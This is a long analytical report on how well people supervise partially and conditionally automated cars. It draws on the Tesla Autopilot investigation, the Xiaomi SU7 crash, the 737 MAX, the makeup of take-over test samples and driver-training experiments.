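| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
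| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

Most drivers made little use of this time. In the 135 incidents where NHTSA could identify the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

The car gave drivers little help. The investigation began with Teslas crashing into emergency vehicles and at other first-responder scenes. Fortune (2022) reported that these scenes were visible for 8 seconds on average, but Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. According to Automotive Fleet, collision warnings sounded in most of the crashes, but only immediately before impact, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. A driver waiting for a signal from the car would have received it too late to react.

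Tesla monitored its drivers by checking for hands on the wheel. In many of the crashes, drivers had their hands on the wheel as required but still took no action. NHTSA inferred that drivers can comply with such a check without paying attention. A torque sensor in the steering column can detect a resting hand but not where the driver is looking.

When a hazard is visible for 8 seconds, even an attentive driver supervising Autopilot has less than 8 seconds to respond. Someone driving by hand can start braking as soon as a parked fire engine comes into view. Someone supervising Autopilot will probably expect the car to brake, since it usually does, and has to decide when to stop waiting. As an illustration, a car travelling at 70 mph would have to start braking about 5 seconds from the fire engine to stop comfortably, at 3 m/s². A driver braking hard, at 8 m/s², could start as late as 2 seconds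 away. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake comfortably therefore has about 3 seconds to realise that it isn't slowing down and hit the brake.

Other Autopilot crashes had different causes. In 111 of them, the driver appears to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the speed control stayed on. In 43 of the 55 that NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed less than 5 seconds later. Some of the drivers may have been watching the road without knowing that they now had to steer. Instruction might have helped them, but a different design probably would have helped more, such as that of the competing systems NHTSA tested, which paused lane centring when the driver steered and resumed it afterwards. In another 145 crashes, the car lost grip, typically on a wet road, and generally left its lane so quickly that few overseers of any kind could have prevented it.

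NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on driver engagement with a system that drivers could use very freely. It also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control. When it closed the investigation, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Tesla had already recalled all its cars with Autopilot in December 2023, after concluding that Autopilot's controls might not be enough for a system that needs constant supervision.

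All of this evidence comes from crashes. NHTSA's figures do not include drivers who looked up in time and braked for a fire engine, so they show how oversight fails but not how often it does.

### Two seconds of warning in Anhui

The Xiaomi crash involved a different problem, since the driver responded quickly. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric saloon carrying three students hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on a motorway in Anhui province, killing all three. The assisted-driving feature was on, and every such feature then available in China was Level 2 or lower, according to TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025).

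In the Chinese newspaper article *小米SU7高速碰撞起火酿惨剧*, 孙 and 张 (2025) describe the log of the journey that Xiaomi published. The driver switched the feature on at 22:27. The car gave a mild distraction alert a minute later and a prompt to hold the wheel at 22:36. At 22:44:24, travelling at 116 km/h, it warned of an obstacle ahead and began to slow down. The driver took over at 22:44:25, turning the wheel and braking. The car hit the barrier between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28, 2 to 4 seconds after the obstacle warning.

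Another Chinese newspaper article, *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), reported that the car was about 64 metres from the obstacle when the alert came and that the driver responded in less than a second. That is faster than the average in nearly all the take-over experiments, but it was still not enough, because a car at 116 km/h covers 64 metres in 2 seconds. Even a driver who braked at 8 m/s² at the instant of the alert would have needed about 65 metres to stop, roughly all the distance available. With a one-second delay, the car would have needed about 97 metres. Swerving might have worked, but only if the driver already knew which way the road went.

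The alert therefore could not serve as a take-over request. TechNode noted that Chinese guidelines from September 2024 suggested at least 10 seconds between a warning and the driver taking control. A Level 2 system does not guarantee that time, because the driver is supposed to have seen the roadworks already. It is unclear whether an attentive driver would have seen them early enough, because the log does not show when the barrier came into view. The log is also the manufacturer's account, released while the police were still investigating.

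The driver may also have misunderstood what the car could do. Xiaomi said its automatic emergency braking could respond to a stationary vehicle at night at up to 120 km/h but did not react to barriers, cones or guardrails. A driver who knew only the first part might reasonably have expected the car to brake. Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* reported that the driver was not the registered owner, so any explanation the dealer gave at the sale may never have reached her.

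A professional's knowledge can make a real difference in a handover. *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025), from the Shanghai news outlet 上观新闻, describes how Kang Lin, a safety tester of assisted-driving systems, approached a damaged "slow" sign at 90 km/h. The character had largely fallen off, leaving a ring of flashing red lights. Kang guessed that the system might mistake it for a red traffic light and moved a foot to the accelerator in advance. The car braked hard, and Kang overrode it almost immediately, which may have prevented a rear-end collision. An ordinary owner would have had to work out what was happening while the car was already braking. This is a single anecdote, but alongside Tempe it suggests that instruction helps overseers who are already watching to recognise an error sooner.

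China's government responded in April 2025 by tightening control over how carmakers market and update these systems. At a meeting with nearly 60 industry representatives, the industry ministry banned the terms "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" from advertisements for driver assistance, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The ministry had introduced its rules on software updates in February, before the crash, and used the meeting to clarify them, according to Energy Connects' *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash*. In September, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s because their motorway assistant might not recognise or respond adequately to extreme situations, and planned to fix them with a software update, according to OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs Due to AI Driving Assist Safety* (2025).

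China's mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers user instructions and training as well as the car's performance, according to 中国政府网's *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems* (2026). Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* reported that the ministry started work on it in 2024, before the crash. About 70% of new passenger cars in China now have Level 2 systems, so a rule on user training will affect most people who buy a new car there.

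### Why the crash counts cannot rank overseers

It is tempting to set one death in Uber's test programme against 14 in Teslas and conclude that trained operators do better, or to point to Tesla's far larger fleet and conclude the opposite. Neither comparison works. The number of crashes depends on three things:

crashes = miles driven × dangerous errors per mile × (1 − catch rate)

A dangerous error here means one that would cause a crash if nobody intervened. Prototypes make more of these errors than finished products, and test fleets drive far fewer miles. The numbers below are invented.

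| | Trained operators in a prototype | Consumers in a finished car |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the automation on | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Dangerous errors per million miles | 1,000 | 10 |
| Total dangerous errors | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Catch rate | 99.9% | 98% |
| Crashes | 1 | 200 |
| Crashes per million miles | 1 | 0.2 |

The consumers have 200 times as many crashes as the trained operators, but only a fifth as many per mile. Neither figure shows that the consumers miss errors 20 times as often. Besides mileage, researchers therefore need to know how many dangerous errors each group faced, including those that someone caught before they caused a crash.

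Crash data from real roads are far from complete. Tesla largely receives data only when a crash sets off an airbag or similar device, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. NHTSA therefore also examined how individual crashes happened, rather than relying on a simple comparison of crash rates between Tesla and its competitors.

Uber's record has the opposite problem because it contains so few serious events. Its test cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. If all those miles were automated, the one death gives a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate of one death per 100,000 miles to one per 22 million miles. Even that range overstates how much the data can show, since the route is of interest only because of the crash. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were also in 37 other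 crashes and incidents in automated mode, but in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, so those 33 provide little evidence about the operator.

Most of the consumer crashes, including the Tesla and Xiaomi cases, involved partial automation, so they are only indirect evidence about conditional automation (Level 3). The Tesla crashes show that consumers often fail to monitor when a design requires it, but a Level 3 design is supposed to remove that requirement. The danger of a late or missing warning applies most directly to Level 3. The Xiaomi driver responded within about a second, and someone reading a phone would have taken longer.

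### The retreat from conditional automation

Direct evidence about Level 3 will accumulate slowly because the manufacturers that pioneered it have pulled back. Mercedes-Benz dropped its Drive Pilot system from the 2026 S-Class, its flagship saloon. In the United States, the system had worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. Buyers paid for the hardware plus $2,500 a year. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributed the decision to the cost and the limited benefit to customers.

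BMW has withdrawn its equivalent, Personal Pilot. Movemnt's *BMW and Mercedes scrap plans for Level 3 autonomy* reported that both companies cited regulatory difficulties and a lack of consumer demand, and it expected the cancellation to be permanent. But Mercedes told WardsAuto that it was moving engineers to a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph and to a driverless Level 4 system. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Stellantis, which owns Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat, had shelved its own Level 3 programme before launch because of high costs, technical challenges and doubts about demand.

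None of these companies is on record as having stopped because its customers failed to take over safely. The manufacturers' stated reasons concern money, rules and the narrow conditions in which the systems worked, so their retreat is not evidence that consumers cannot manage a Level 3 handover. Bazilinskyy and colleagues argue that human factors contributed to the setbacks, citing frequent take-over requests and the difficulty of keeping drivers suitably engaged. This is their interpretation, but it is plausible, since people will pay less for a feature that keeps handing the driving back to them.

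China is still preparing for Level 3. Its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechNode. In the West, manufacturers are offering more capable Level 2 systems instead. BMW's replacement for its Level 3 system allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h for a fraction of the cost, according to S&P Global Mobility (2026). S&P expects advanced Level 2 systems to spread much faster than Level 3 until 2030. Mercedes owners in California could once look away from the road in a 40 mph traffic jam, but in the new model they will have to watch it the whole way.

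## Who takes part in the tests that approve an oversight design?

Before selling a machine that needs human oversight, a manufacturer has to find out whether people can oversee it. It can test its own staff, professional drivers or members of the public, usually for an hour or two with a researcher nearby. Buyers use the product alone for years. These differences can make oversight look better in the test than it will be in use, even if every measurement is accurate.

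### How a test differs from ordinary use

Participants in driving studies are a selected group, because they have volunteered, turned up sober and agreed to follow instructions. Researchers also tend to recruit people who are easy to reach. Zhang and colleagues note that simpler simulators are usually at universities, where the participants are mostly students, while companies with more realistic simulators tend to recruit middle-aged drivers. They list fatigue and alcohol among the possible influences on take-over time that their analysis could not cover.

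Participants then learn things from a briefing that a buyer may never learn. They find out what the take-over request looks and sounds like, and often practise responding to it. They also learn, if only by implication, that the car will need them to take over, because that is what the experiment tests.

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who could anticipate a request to take control did so 0.54 seconds sooner on average than drivers who could not, in experiments that compared the two directly. Drivers could anticipate requests that came on a regular schedule or followed cues such as the traffic or the weather. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 20 metres in 0.54 seconds. The estimate rests on five or fewer studies, and it probably understates the effect of real surprise, because even the drivers who could not predict when the request would come knew that they were in an experiment.

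Repetition has a larger effect. Drivers took back control 1.00 second faster the second time than the first, and a car at the same speed travels 36 metres in that time. The two effects should not be added together, since drivers are faster the second time partly because they now expect a request. Of the 129 studies in the analysis, 92 tested the same people under several conditions, and Zhang and colleagues advise caution in interpreting response times from repeated trials.

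Averaging over repeated trials can hide a poor first response. Suppose, as an invented example, that each participant takes over five times, and that 10% miss the time limit on the first attempt but only 2% on each of the other four. The average miss rate is 3.6%, but the 10% rate better describes an owner who gets one emergency request a year. For routine requests, such as at the motorway exit on a daily commute, the rate from later attempts may be more realistic.

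Observation and short sessions mainly affect whether people pay attention. A participant with a researcher in the next seat has a reason to watch the road, and an hour may be too short for boredom or misplaced trust to build up. Google's commuters became less attentive over several weeks despite the camera. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study in which new users of a Level 2 car reported doing more unrelated things as they gained experience, and feeling less uneasy about not monitoring it closely. Practice speeds up the response to a signal within an hour, but over weeks it can reduce the attention needed to notice an error that comes without one. A short experiment with many take-overs measures the faster response but misses the later decline in attention.

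Some features of tests make people perform worse than they would on the road. For example, drivers may not hurry in a simulator, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite research in which drivers responded faster on real roads. A manufacturer cannot correct for all the errors in its tests by adding a fixed margin to the results, because some errors overstate performance, others understate it, and their sizes vary.

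### Carmakers' own employees

A carmaker's most convenient test participants are its own employees. To find out how often companies use them, Radun, Nilsonne and colleagues searched 11 traffic-safety journals for papers published between 2011 and 2015 with at least one author from a car manufacturer (*Company employees as experimental participants in traffic safety research*). Of the 95 papers they found, 38 had no human participants or did not study behaviour relevant to traffic safety. The other 57 divided as follows:

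| Participants | Papers |
|---|---|
| Employees of the car company | 9 |
| People from outside the company | 21 |
| University staff or students | 6 |
| No clear information | 21 |

A quarter of the 36 papers with clear information used company employees as participants. If all 21 unclear papers did too, the share would be 30 of 57, just over half.

Even then, such studies would be a tiny part of the published research. The nine papers are 0.13% of the 6,763 that the journals printed in those years, and all 30 would be 0.44%. Those percentages may not hold for take-over experiments in particular, because the total covers every subject the journals deal with. But fewer than 2% of the papers had any author from a carmaker, so most published take-over studies probably do not test company staff. Unpublished research is the larger concern. Radun and colleagues think most in-house studies probably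 remain unpublished, and a manufacturer may well rely on those when it decides that a feature is ready.

Two of the nine papers show how hard it can be for outsiders to judge a sample. In one, BMW employees tried a cruise control that adapted to how busy the driver was. They were unpaid, half had used a driving simulator before, and the researchers excluded 18 of the 65 because of technical problems. The researchers recommended the system as a next step in driver assistance. In the other, researchers tested a steering aid on "63 unbiased participants", according to the abstract. When Radun and colleagues wrote to the lead author, they learned that the participants came from a pool of employees of BMW and its close business partners.

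The same difficulty affects research on take-over times. An often-cited 2015 experiment by Zeeb and two co-authors recruited participants from the volunteer database of Daimler, the maker of Mercedes cars. Radun and colleagues could not establish whether those volunteers included employees, because the paper referred readers to an unpublished master's thesis.

Employees may want the product to succeed, or may do what they think the experimenter hopes for, which psychologists call the good subject effect. Colleagues can also tell one another what happens in the experiment, and an engineer may understand a warning that would puzzle a customer. Radun and colleagues argue that such effects could bias results, but they do not measure any of them. One of the four journal editors who answered their survey thought the risk was low when participants do not know what result the researchers expect,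 or when the measure is basic, such as gaze direction. Staff are probably a worse guide to whether customers will understand or like a feature than to how fast customers can reach a steering wheel.

### Who drove in Europe's largest trials?

L3Pilot was a €68 million research project that tested Level 3 driving on public roads in seven European countries. Volkswagen led it, and 34 organisations took part. It did not approve any car for sale, but it shows whom manufacturers were able to put behind the wheel. *Open Data Supplementing Information* (Weber, Hiller and colleagues, 2022) gives the numbers.

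| | Motorway and traffic-jam driving | City driving | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and safety drivers | 143 | 17 | 4 |
| Ordinary drivers | 338 | 0 | 85 |
| People in a passenger seat | 0 | 160 | 3 |
| Total | 481 | 177 | 92 |

Ordinary drivers made up 70% of the project's participants on motorways, but no ordinary driver drove in cities. The 160 passengers could report whether they felt safe, but their answers do not show whether they would have noticed a cyclist the car had missed.

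The "ordinary" drivers in these trials could include carmakers' own employees. As the trials were getting under way, Innamaa, Merat and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological challenges related to real-world automated driving pilots*, defined ordinary drivers as members of the public with no experience of the automation. They added that safety and the law would often limit participation to trained safety drivers or the carmaker's employees, and that employees new to the system often needed a safety driver beside them. The published count does not separate employees from other ordinary drivers. Among those who filled in the motorway questionnaire, at least 72% of the ordinary drivers from the road trials were men, compared with 52% of those in the accompanying simulator studies. That difference would fit recruitment from a carmaker's workforce, but it could have other causes.

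Some of the cars had a second set of pedals so that a trained safety driver in the passenger seat could intervene. This was a sensible precaution with a prototype, but it changes what the test measures, because a buyer would have no such backup. Drivers may relax if they know somebody else can brake, or concentrate harder if they feel watched. Innamaa and colleagues say only that the safety driver's presence may influence behaviour.

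In the project, trained and ordinary drivers tested the same kinds of system under common procedures, which is close to the comparison needed to measure how the two groups differ. But the project asked only the ordinary drivers to rate how critical a take-over had been, on a scale from harmless to uncontrollable, and only where a site's safety rules allowed the question during the drive. It also merged results from different sites to prevent comparisons between manufacturers, so outsiders cannot tell whether one company's customers would struggle more than another's.

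The L3Pilot project ran separate experiments with ordinary drivers in safe and virtual environments to study uses that were too risky or legally difficult to test on the road. About 600 people took part, according to L3Pilot's *Joint European effort boosts automated driving* (2021). These experiments could include dangerous failures, but they had the usual limits of simulators.

Innamaa and colleagues acknowledge that trials like these give only partly indicative results. They want large field tests once the systems mature. In these tests, people would use the cars in their daily lives, typically for at least several weeks, with no experimenter on board and no instructions about where to drive. Such a test is ethical only if the car is already safe enough for an untrained person to use unsupervised. Manufacturers therefore tend to get the most realistic evidence about untrained overseers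 last, after they have settled most of the design.

### Eight people who kept watching

In a Dutch experiment, eight professional driving assessors sat at a dummy steering wheel in the back of a car, watching the road on a screen and through the side windows. They were free to look away but kept monitoring the traffic, with only a few lapses, such as when one of them briefly checked a phone. The experiment shows how easily a study of experts could be taken as a prediction of how customers will behave.

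The eight assessors had little opportunity to lose interest. The main part of the drive lasted 73 minutes on average, and they received 84 separate take-over requests, or about one every seven minutes for each assessor. They also took over 43 times without a request, often to keep up with the traffic. Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest that when requests come this often, staying attentive may take less effort than switching back and forth. The four experimenters differed in how readily they issued requests, and some let large gaps open in front of the car, which prompted many of the voluntary take-overs.

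Eight people can reveal a problem or suggest what good practice looks like. For example, several assessors were puzzled when a request had no visible cause, and one wondered whether they had missed something. If experts react this way, a manufacturer should expect customers to do the same. But eight people are far too few to show that a lapse is rare. Even if all eight had watched the road throughout, lapses could still be common. If 31% of all assessors would look away, a random sample of eight would have a 5% chance of including none of them.

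Testing whether expertise or something else made the experts attentive would require a comparison group of ordinary drivers in the same car and traffic, with the same instructions. Some participants in both groups would have to drive without thinking aloud, since describing the traffic forces people to look at it. One assessor attributed the experts' alertness to occupational habit, and another said that ordinary drivers would probably check the mirrors less often.

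Bazilinskyy and colleagues deliberately chose experts, which makes sense because they wanted a standard against which an examiner could judge a learner. They warn that the assessors may not behave like average drivers, who tend to trust the system too much, and they call for larger studies with non-experts. They also note that a Dutch driving test lasts only about half an hour, so an examiner could not check whether a candidate stays attentive over a long automated drive.

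### The response Boeing assumed

When regulators approved Boeing's 737 MAX, they relied on assumptions about how pilots would respond that proved wrong in service. Two of the aircraft crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

Boeing had added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly during a normal climb, and the pilots had to stop it.

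The NTSB examined Boeing's assumptions about those pilots in a September 2019 report. Boeing expected them to recognise the unwanted movement, pull back on the control column and immediately use the trim switches to relieve the force on it. If the movement continued, it expected them to follow a memorised procedure and cut power to the motor causing it. These assumptions followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. They allowed Boeing to classify an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" that requires less rigorous analysis.

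Boeing used its own test pilots to check the assumptions in a simulator. The simulator moved the tail surface as MCAS would have, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the column and noticed the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure that could set off MCAS, or the several other warnings that failure would have triggered. The pilots therefore faced one fault with fairly clear symptoms.

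The airline crews faced far more problems at once. On both accident flights, the control column began to shake soon after take-off, as it normally does to warn of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed about speed and altitude. The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the trim switches before handing over to the first officer, who used them too little to keep the nose up. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, with a third pilot in the cockpit. They cut the power to the trim motor and landed safely.

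The Ethiopian crew also cut the power to the trim motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. The flight data suggest that they switched the power back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. The three crews responded differently, and the NTSB found that none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions.

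The choice of test pilots was only part of the problem. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator in 2012, and had described the result as catastrophic. The guidance assumed a response within 4 seconds. Even if such slow responses are rare, one can be enough to destroy an aircraft. Boeing therefore had a warning from a highly trained evaluator years before the first crash.

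The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account all the alerts a fault could produce, and to change the design, procedures or training wherever pilots might not respond as the company had assumed. It asked for the same review of other US-certified airliners. It also called for better ways to validate assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures, and for cockpit tools that help pilots decide which problem to deal with first.

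Airline pilots, unlike car buyers, are trained, licensed and regularly tested, so the Boeing case does not show what happens when an untrained public replaces professionals. The problem was that the test conditions differed from those of the job. If Boeing had put hundreds of airline pilots through the same simplified exercise, many might have passed. A carmaker could make the same mistake even with a representative sample of customers if it tested them only with a clear take-over request on a quiet road, and never with a missing request or three warnings at once.

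## How much does training help, and will consumers take it?

A short training session can greatly improve drivers' performance in a simulator on the same day. In one experiment, drivers who had practised spotting an automated system's limits caught more than three times as many failures as drivers who had only read about them. Trained drivers also look up sooner after a take-over request, but they handle the car only slightly better, if at all. There is little evidence on whether these benefits last beyond the first week. Many owners never receive formal instruction.

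### Catching a failure without a warning

Training has its largest effect on the hardest task, noticing without a warning that a Level 2 car has reached its limits. Ebadi and Roberts (2020), in *Training to Improve Drivers’ Behavior When Partial Driving Automation Fails*, randomly assigned 36 drivers, mostly in their early twenties, to three kinds of training. One group worked through 14 traffic scenes on a computer, each a series of snapshots from the driver's seat. In seven scenes the car was approaching something it might not handle, such as worn lane markings or a cyclist crossing the road, and the driver had to click a button to take over. Drivers who missed one got an explanation and up to two more attempts. A second group read the relevant parts of an owner's manual and took a quiz on them. A placebo group learned about unrelated features, such as automatic parking, and also took a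 quiz.

Everyone then drove through ten simulated scenarios, seven of which called for a take-over. The drivers who had practised on the computer took over successfully 92% of the time, compared with 27% for those who had read the manual and 24% for the placebo group. Ebadi and Roberts also concluded from drivers' behaviour in the three harmless scenarios that practice had not made them overly sensitive.

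The manual readers did badly, barely better than people who had learned about parking, even though their conditions were better than most owners will have. They read only the relevant sections, knew they would be quizzed, and drove immediately afterwards.

The test favoured the practice group. It used the same kinds of situation as the training, including roadworks and an oversized truck, and seven of the ten scenarios contained a hazard, whereas an owner may drive for months without meeting one. The pandemic also kept the sample small. A gap of 65 percentage points is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but I would be surprised if it were as wide on a real road.

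Other experiments suggest that drivers need more than a description of what the car cannot do. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2024) compared training about the system's limits, training about the driver's responsibility, and no training. Only the training about responsibility helped, and it helped more with events it had covered. This seems to conflict with the success of the computer program, which taught only limits. The most likely explanation is that the program made people act on each limit and corrected their mistakes, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

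Manuals are more useful when the driver has to decide whether to switch the automation on. In *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, Merriman, Revell and Plant gave 45 drivers an owner's manual, a training package or no training. The package combined 20 video clips, questions and feedback with an acronym for the steps to follow. The drivers then used a simulator that presented both safe and unsafe conditions for automation. Both the manual and the package led to better decisions than no training, and the package also reduced the effort of deciding. A driver who remembers the rules can apply them before pressing the button, whereas a driver supervising the car has to notice when a rule becomes relevant.

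Manuals can also teach people to answer questions correctly. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 36 middle-aged and older drivers received either owners' manuals, a summary with pictures on a tablet, or eight practice scenarios in a simulator. The manuals raised true-or-false scores by 28 percentage points and multiple-choice scores by 49. Right after the training, the tablet summary raised multiple-choice scores by 18 points more than the manuals did, while simulator practice raised true-or-false scores by 17 points less. Neither difference was statistically reliable about a week later.

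In a road test averaging 37 minutes, the tablet group switched on lane keeping 1.4 times as often as the manual group. Zhang, Guo and colleagues present this as safer engagement, but switching a system on more often shows that people are comfortable with the controls, not that they would catch an error. Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025) found in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding* that training improves understanding, but called for more research on whether it leads to safer driving.

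### Looking before taking over

A Level 3 car signals when its driver must take over, so the driver mainly needs to know what to do after that signal. In *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020) taught a routine they call CHAT, for "check, assess, takeover". Drivers check themselves, the mirrors, the blind spot and any hazards, then assess their position, the road and their next step before taking the controls.

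Eleven drivers spent 15 minutes on narrated slides that explained the driver's role in a Level 3 car and had them rehearse the routine on a picture of a traffic scene. Another 13 spent the same time reading a manual modelled on Tesla's. Most participants were staff or postgraduate students at the University of Nottingham. They brought their own things to do during the ten minutes of automated driving. The automated driving ended with a 60-second warning and a 10-second countdown. Another car tailgated them for that whole minute and was clearly visible in the mirrors.

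| Average per driver, unless stated | CHAT training | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror checks while the car drove itself | 37.8 | 15.8 |
| Mirror checks between the warning and manual driving | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Time from the warning to the first look at the road or mirrors | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Further time before leaving the other activity for good | 1.8 s | 11.2 s |
| Drivers who noticed the tailgating car | 10 of 11 | 3 of 13 |

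The trained group's rate was 91% (10 of 11), compared with 23% for the manual readers. Because the groups were small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 59% to 100% and 5% to 54%. They do not overlap, so the training almost certainly helped in this test, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The training also suited the hazard, because the slides told drivers to check their mirrors and the danger was visible there. The experiment therefore shows that people will follow a simple routine minutes after learning it, but not that they would spot other kinds of hazard. A summary of the study by the University of Nottingham (2020) acknowledges that the training probably motivated drivers to behave in a particular way, and that a checklist cannot replace knowledge and practice.

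The CHAT drivers may have responded sooner partly because more of them were not doing anything else when the warning came (five of 11, compared with three of the 13 manual readers). The training may have kept them from starting another task, or the difference may have been chance. With a minute to respond, the manual readers also had little reason to hurry. They first looked up after 21 seconds on average, about twice the UN rule's 10-second minimum, but they might well have looked up sooner if the car had given them only 10 seconds.

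### Faster, but not much smoother

In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues tested more urgent takeover requests, which gave drivers 6 or 10 seconds before they reached roadworks or dense fog. The 48 participants had held a licence for no more than a year and had never used advanced driver assistance. While the simulated car drove itself, the participants did sums or a memory task on a screen.

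There were three groups of 16 drivers. The first received basic instructions on using the system. The second also discussed real crashes and learned about the car's limits, the effects of distraction and drivers' legal responsibility. The third did all of this, then practised the steps of a take-over four times, with feedback after each attempt. The table compares the second and third groups with the first.

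| Measure | Explanation | Explanation and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the task screen before a request | 15 points lower | 23 points lower |
| Share of time looking at the road ahead before a request | 11 points higher | 13 points higher |
| Take-over time | 0.85 s shorter | 0.82 s shorter |
| Average distance from the lane centre | No reliable difference | 0.11 m smaller |
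| Self-rated workload, on a 20-point scale | No reliable difference | 2.4 points lower |
| Hardest braking | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Trust in the automation | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

At 120 km/h, a car covers about 28 metres in 0.85 seconds, so the faster response could matter in an emergency. Drivers who practised responded no faster than those who only received an explanation, perhaps because all three groups had already responded to one take-over request in a warm-up drive. The extra practice mainly made the take-over feel easier and the steering a little steadier, an improvement of 11 centimetres in a motorway lane more than three metres wide.

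Drivers who had practised also completed fewer of the tasks on the screen. This is good for safety, but it takes away part of what a Level 3 buyer paid for. Someone who bought the car to answer email in traffic may follow the training for a week and then stop because it gets in the way of doing so.

Shaw and colleagues found no clear improvement in driving after the handover either. The two groups held their lanes about equally well in the first 10 seconds. This is not surprising, because the training had not taught steering or braking.

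Car control seems to depend more on years of driving. In Dai, Han and colleagues (2026), *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover*, 26 novice and 25 experienced drivers took over control of a simulated Level 3 car in two conflict scenarios. The experienced drivers strayed less from their lane and had lower sideways acceleration. This is evidence about driving skill, not about training in the automation. A programmer's skill is likewise different from knowing how a coding agent fails. Researchers also cannot randomly assign driving experience, so age or temperament may explain part of the difference.

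Carmakers can therefore use a few slides to teach new drivers to look up sooner, but the slides cannot give them an experienced driver's control of the car.

None of the training experiments described here reported how many crashes the training prevented. The successful take-overs in Ebadi and Roberts's experiment are the closest evidence, because each scenario contained something the car might have mishandled. Better quiz scores are much weaker evidence, and extra mirror checks fall between the two.

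### After the first week

There is little evidence on how long the effects of training last. The drivers who studied manuals, tablets or simulator scenarios returned within about a week, and their scores had hardly fallen. The manual group kept 25 of the 28 points it had gained on true-or-false questions. But the drivers took the final quiz straight after driving a car with the features they had studied, which may have refreshed their memory. Wang and colleagues tested their drivers only immediately after the training, and Shaw and colleagues say that whether the new behaviour lasts in the long term still needs to be checked.

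Months of trouble-free use could undo training in two ways. The first is forgetting. Zhang, Guo and colleagues cite a study of adaptive cruise control in which drivers tended to forget the limits they never encountered. This is a serious problem for oversight, because drivers are most likely to forget the rare failures, which are the ones they most need to remember. A driver who takes a sharp bend every day is reminded daily that the car handles it poorly, but gets no such reminder that the car may not detect a fallen tree.

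The second is that people may remember the lesson but stop acting on it. In an earlier experiment at Nottingham, which Shaw and colleagues summarise, researchers gave drivers specific instructions about their role and had them use a simulated Level 3 car for a daily commute over a week. The drivers became better at controlling the car after a handover, but each day they stayed on their phones or other activities for longer and put less effort into checking the traffic. Safe-D's *Driver Training for Automated Vehicle Technology*, a project summary from Virginia Tech, similarly reports that drivers' behaviour and attitudes changed with time and experience while their knowledge of the systems stayed the same. A driver could therefore do well on a quiz after six months despite having stopped checking the traffic.

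In the CHAT experiment, drivers who had read the manual trusted the automation more after one uneventful 20-minute drive in the simulator, while trust among the trained drivers stayed level. This suggests that training might slow the growth of complacency, but to protect an owner it would have to keep doing so over hundreds of uneventful drives.

Experience alone doesn't give drivers all the knowledge that training can. *When It Comes to New Vehicle Technology, Practice Doesn’t Make Perfect* (2022), from the American motoring organisation AAA, reported on new owners who taught themselves to use driver assistance. After six months they understood it better than at the start, but still less well than another group who had received a brief, intensive hands-on session. A small group of owners had also become overconfident. We can't tell from this comparison, however, how much the instructed drivers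 would remember after six months of using the technology themselves.

### Will buyers take the training?

Drivers often accept training that is short and hard to overlook. Greatbatch, Young and colleagues studied this in *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity. They told 61 people with little or no experience of Level 2 systems that they would be trying out a prototype electric car, which was really a Ford with its badges covered. The participants had to drive a 107-mile route and use the automation when it was safe, but nobody told them to do any training.

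Every driver found a three-page flip-book on the passenger seat. Half could also watch a video of about three minutes while parked. The car offered the others six short audio messages at quiet points during the drive.

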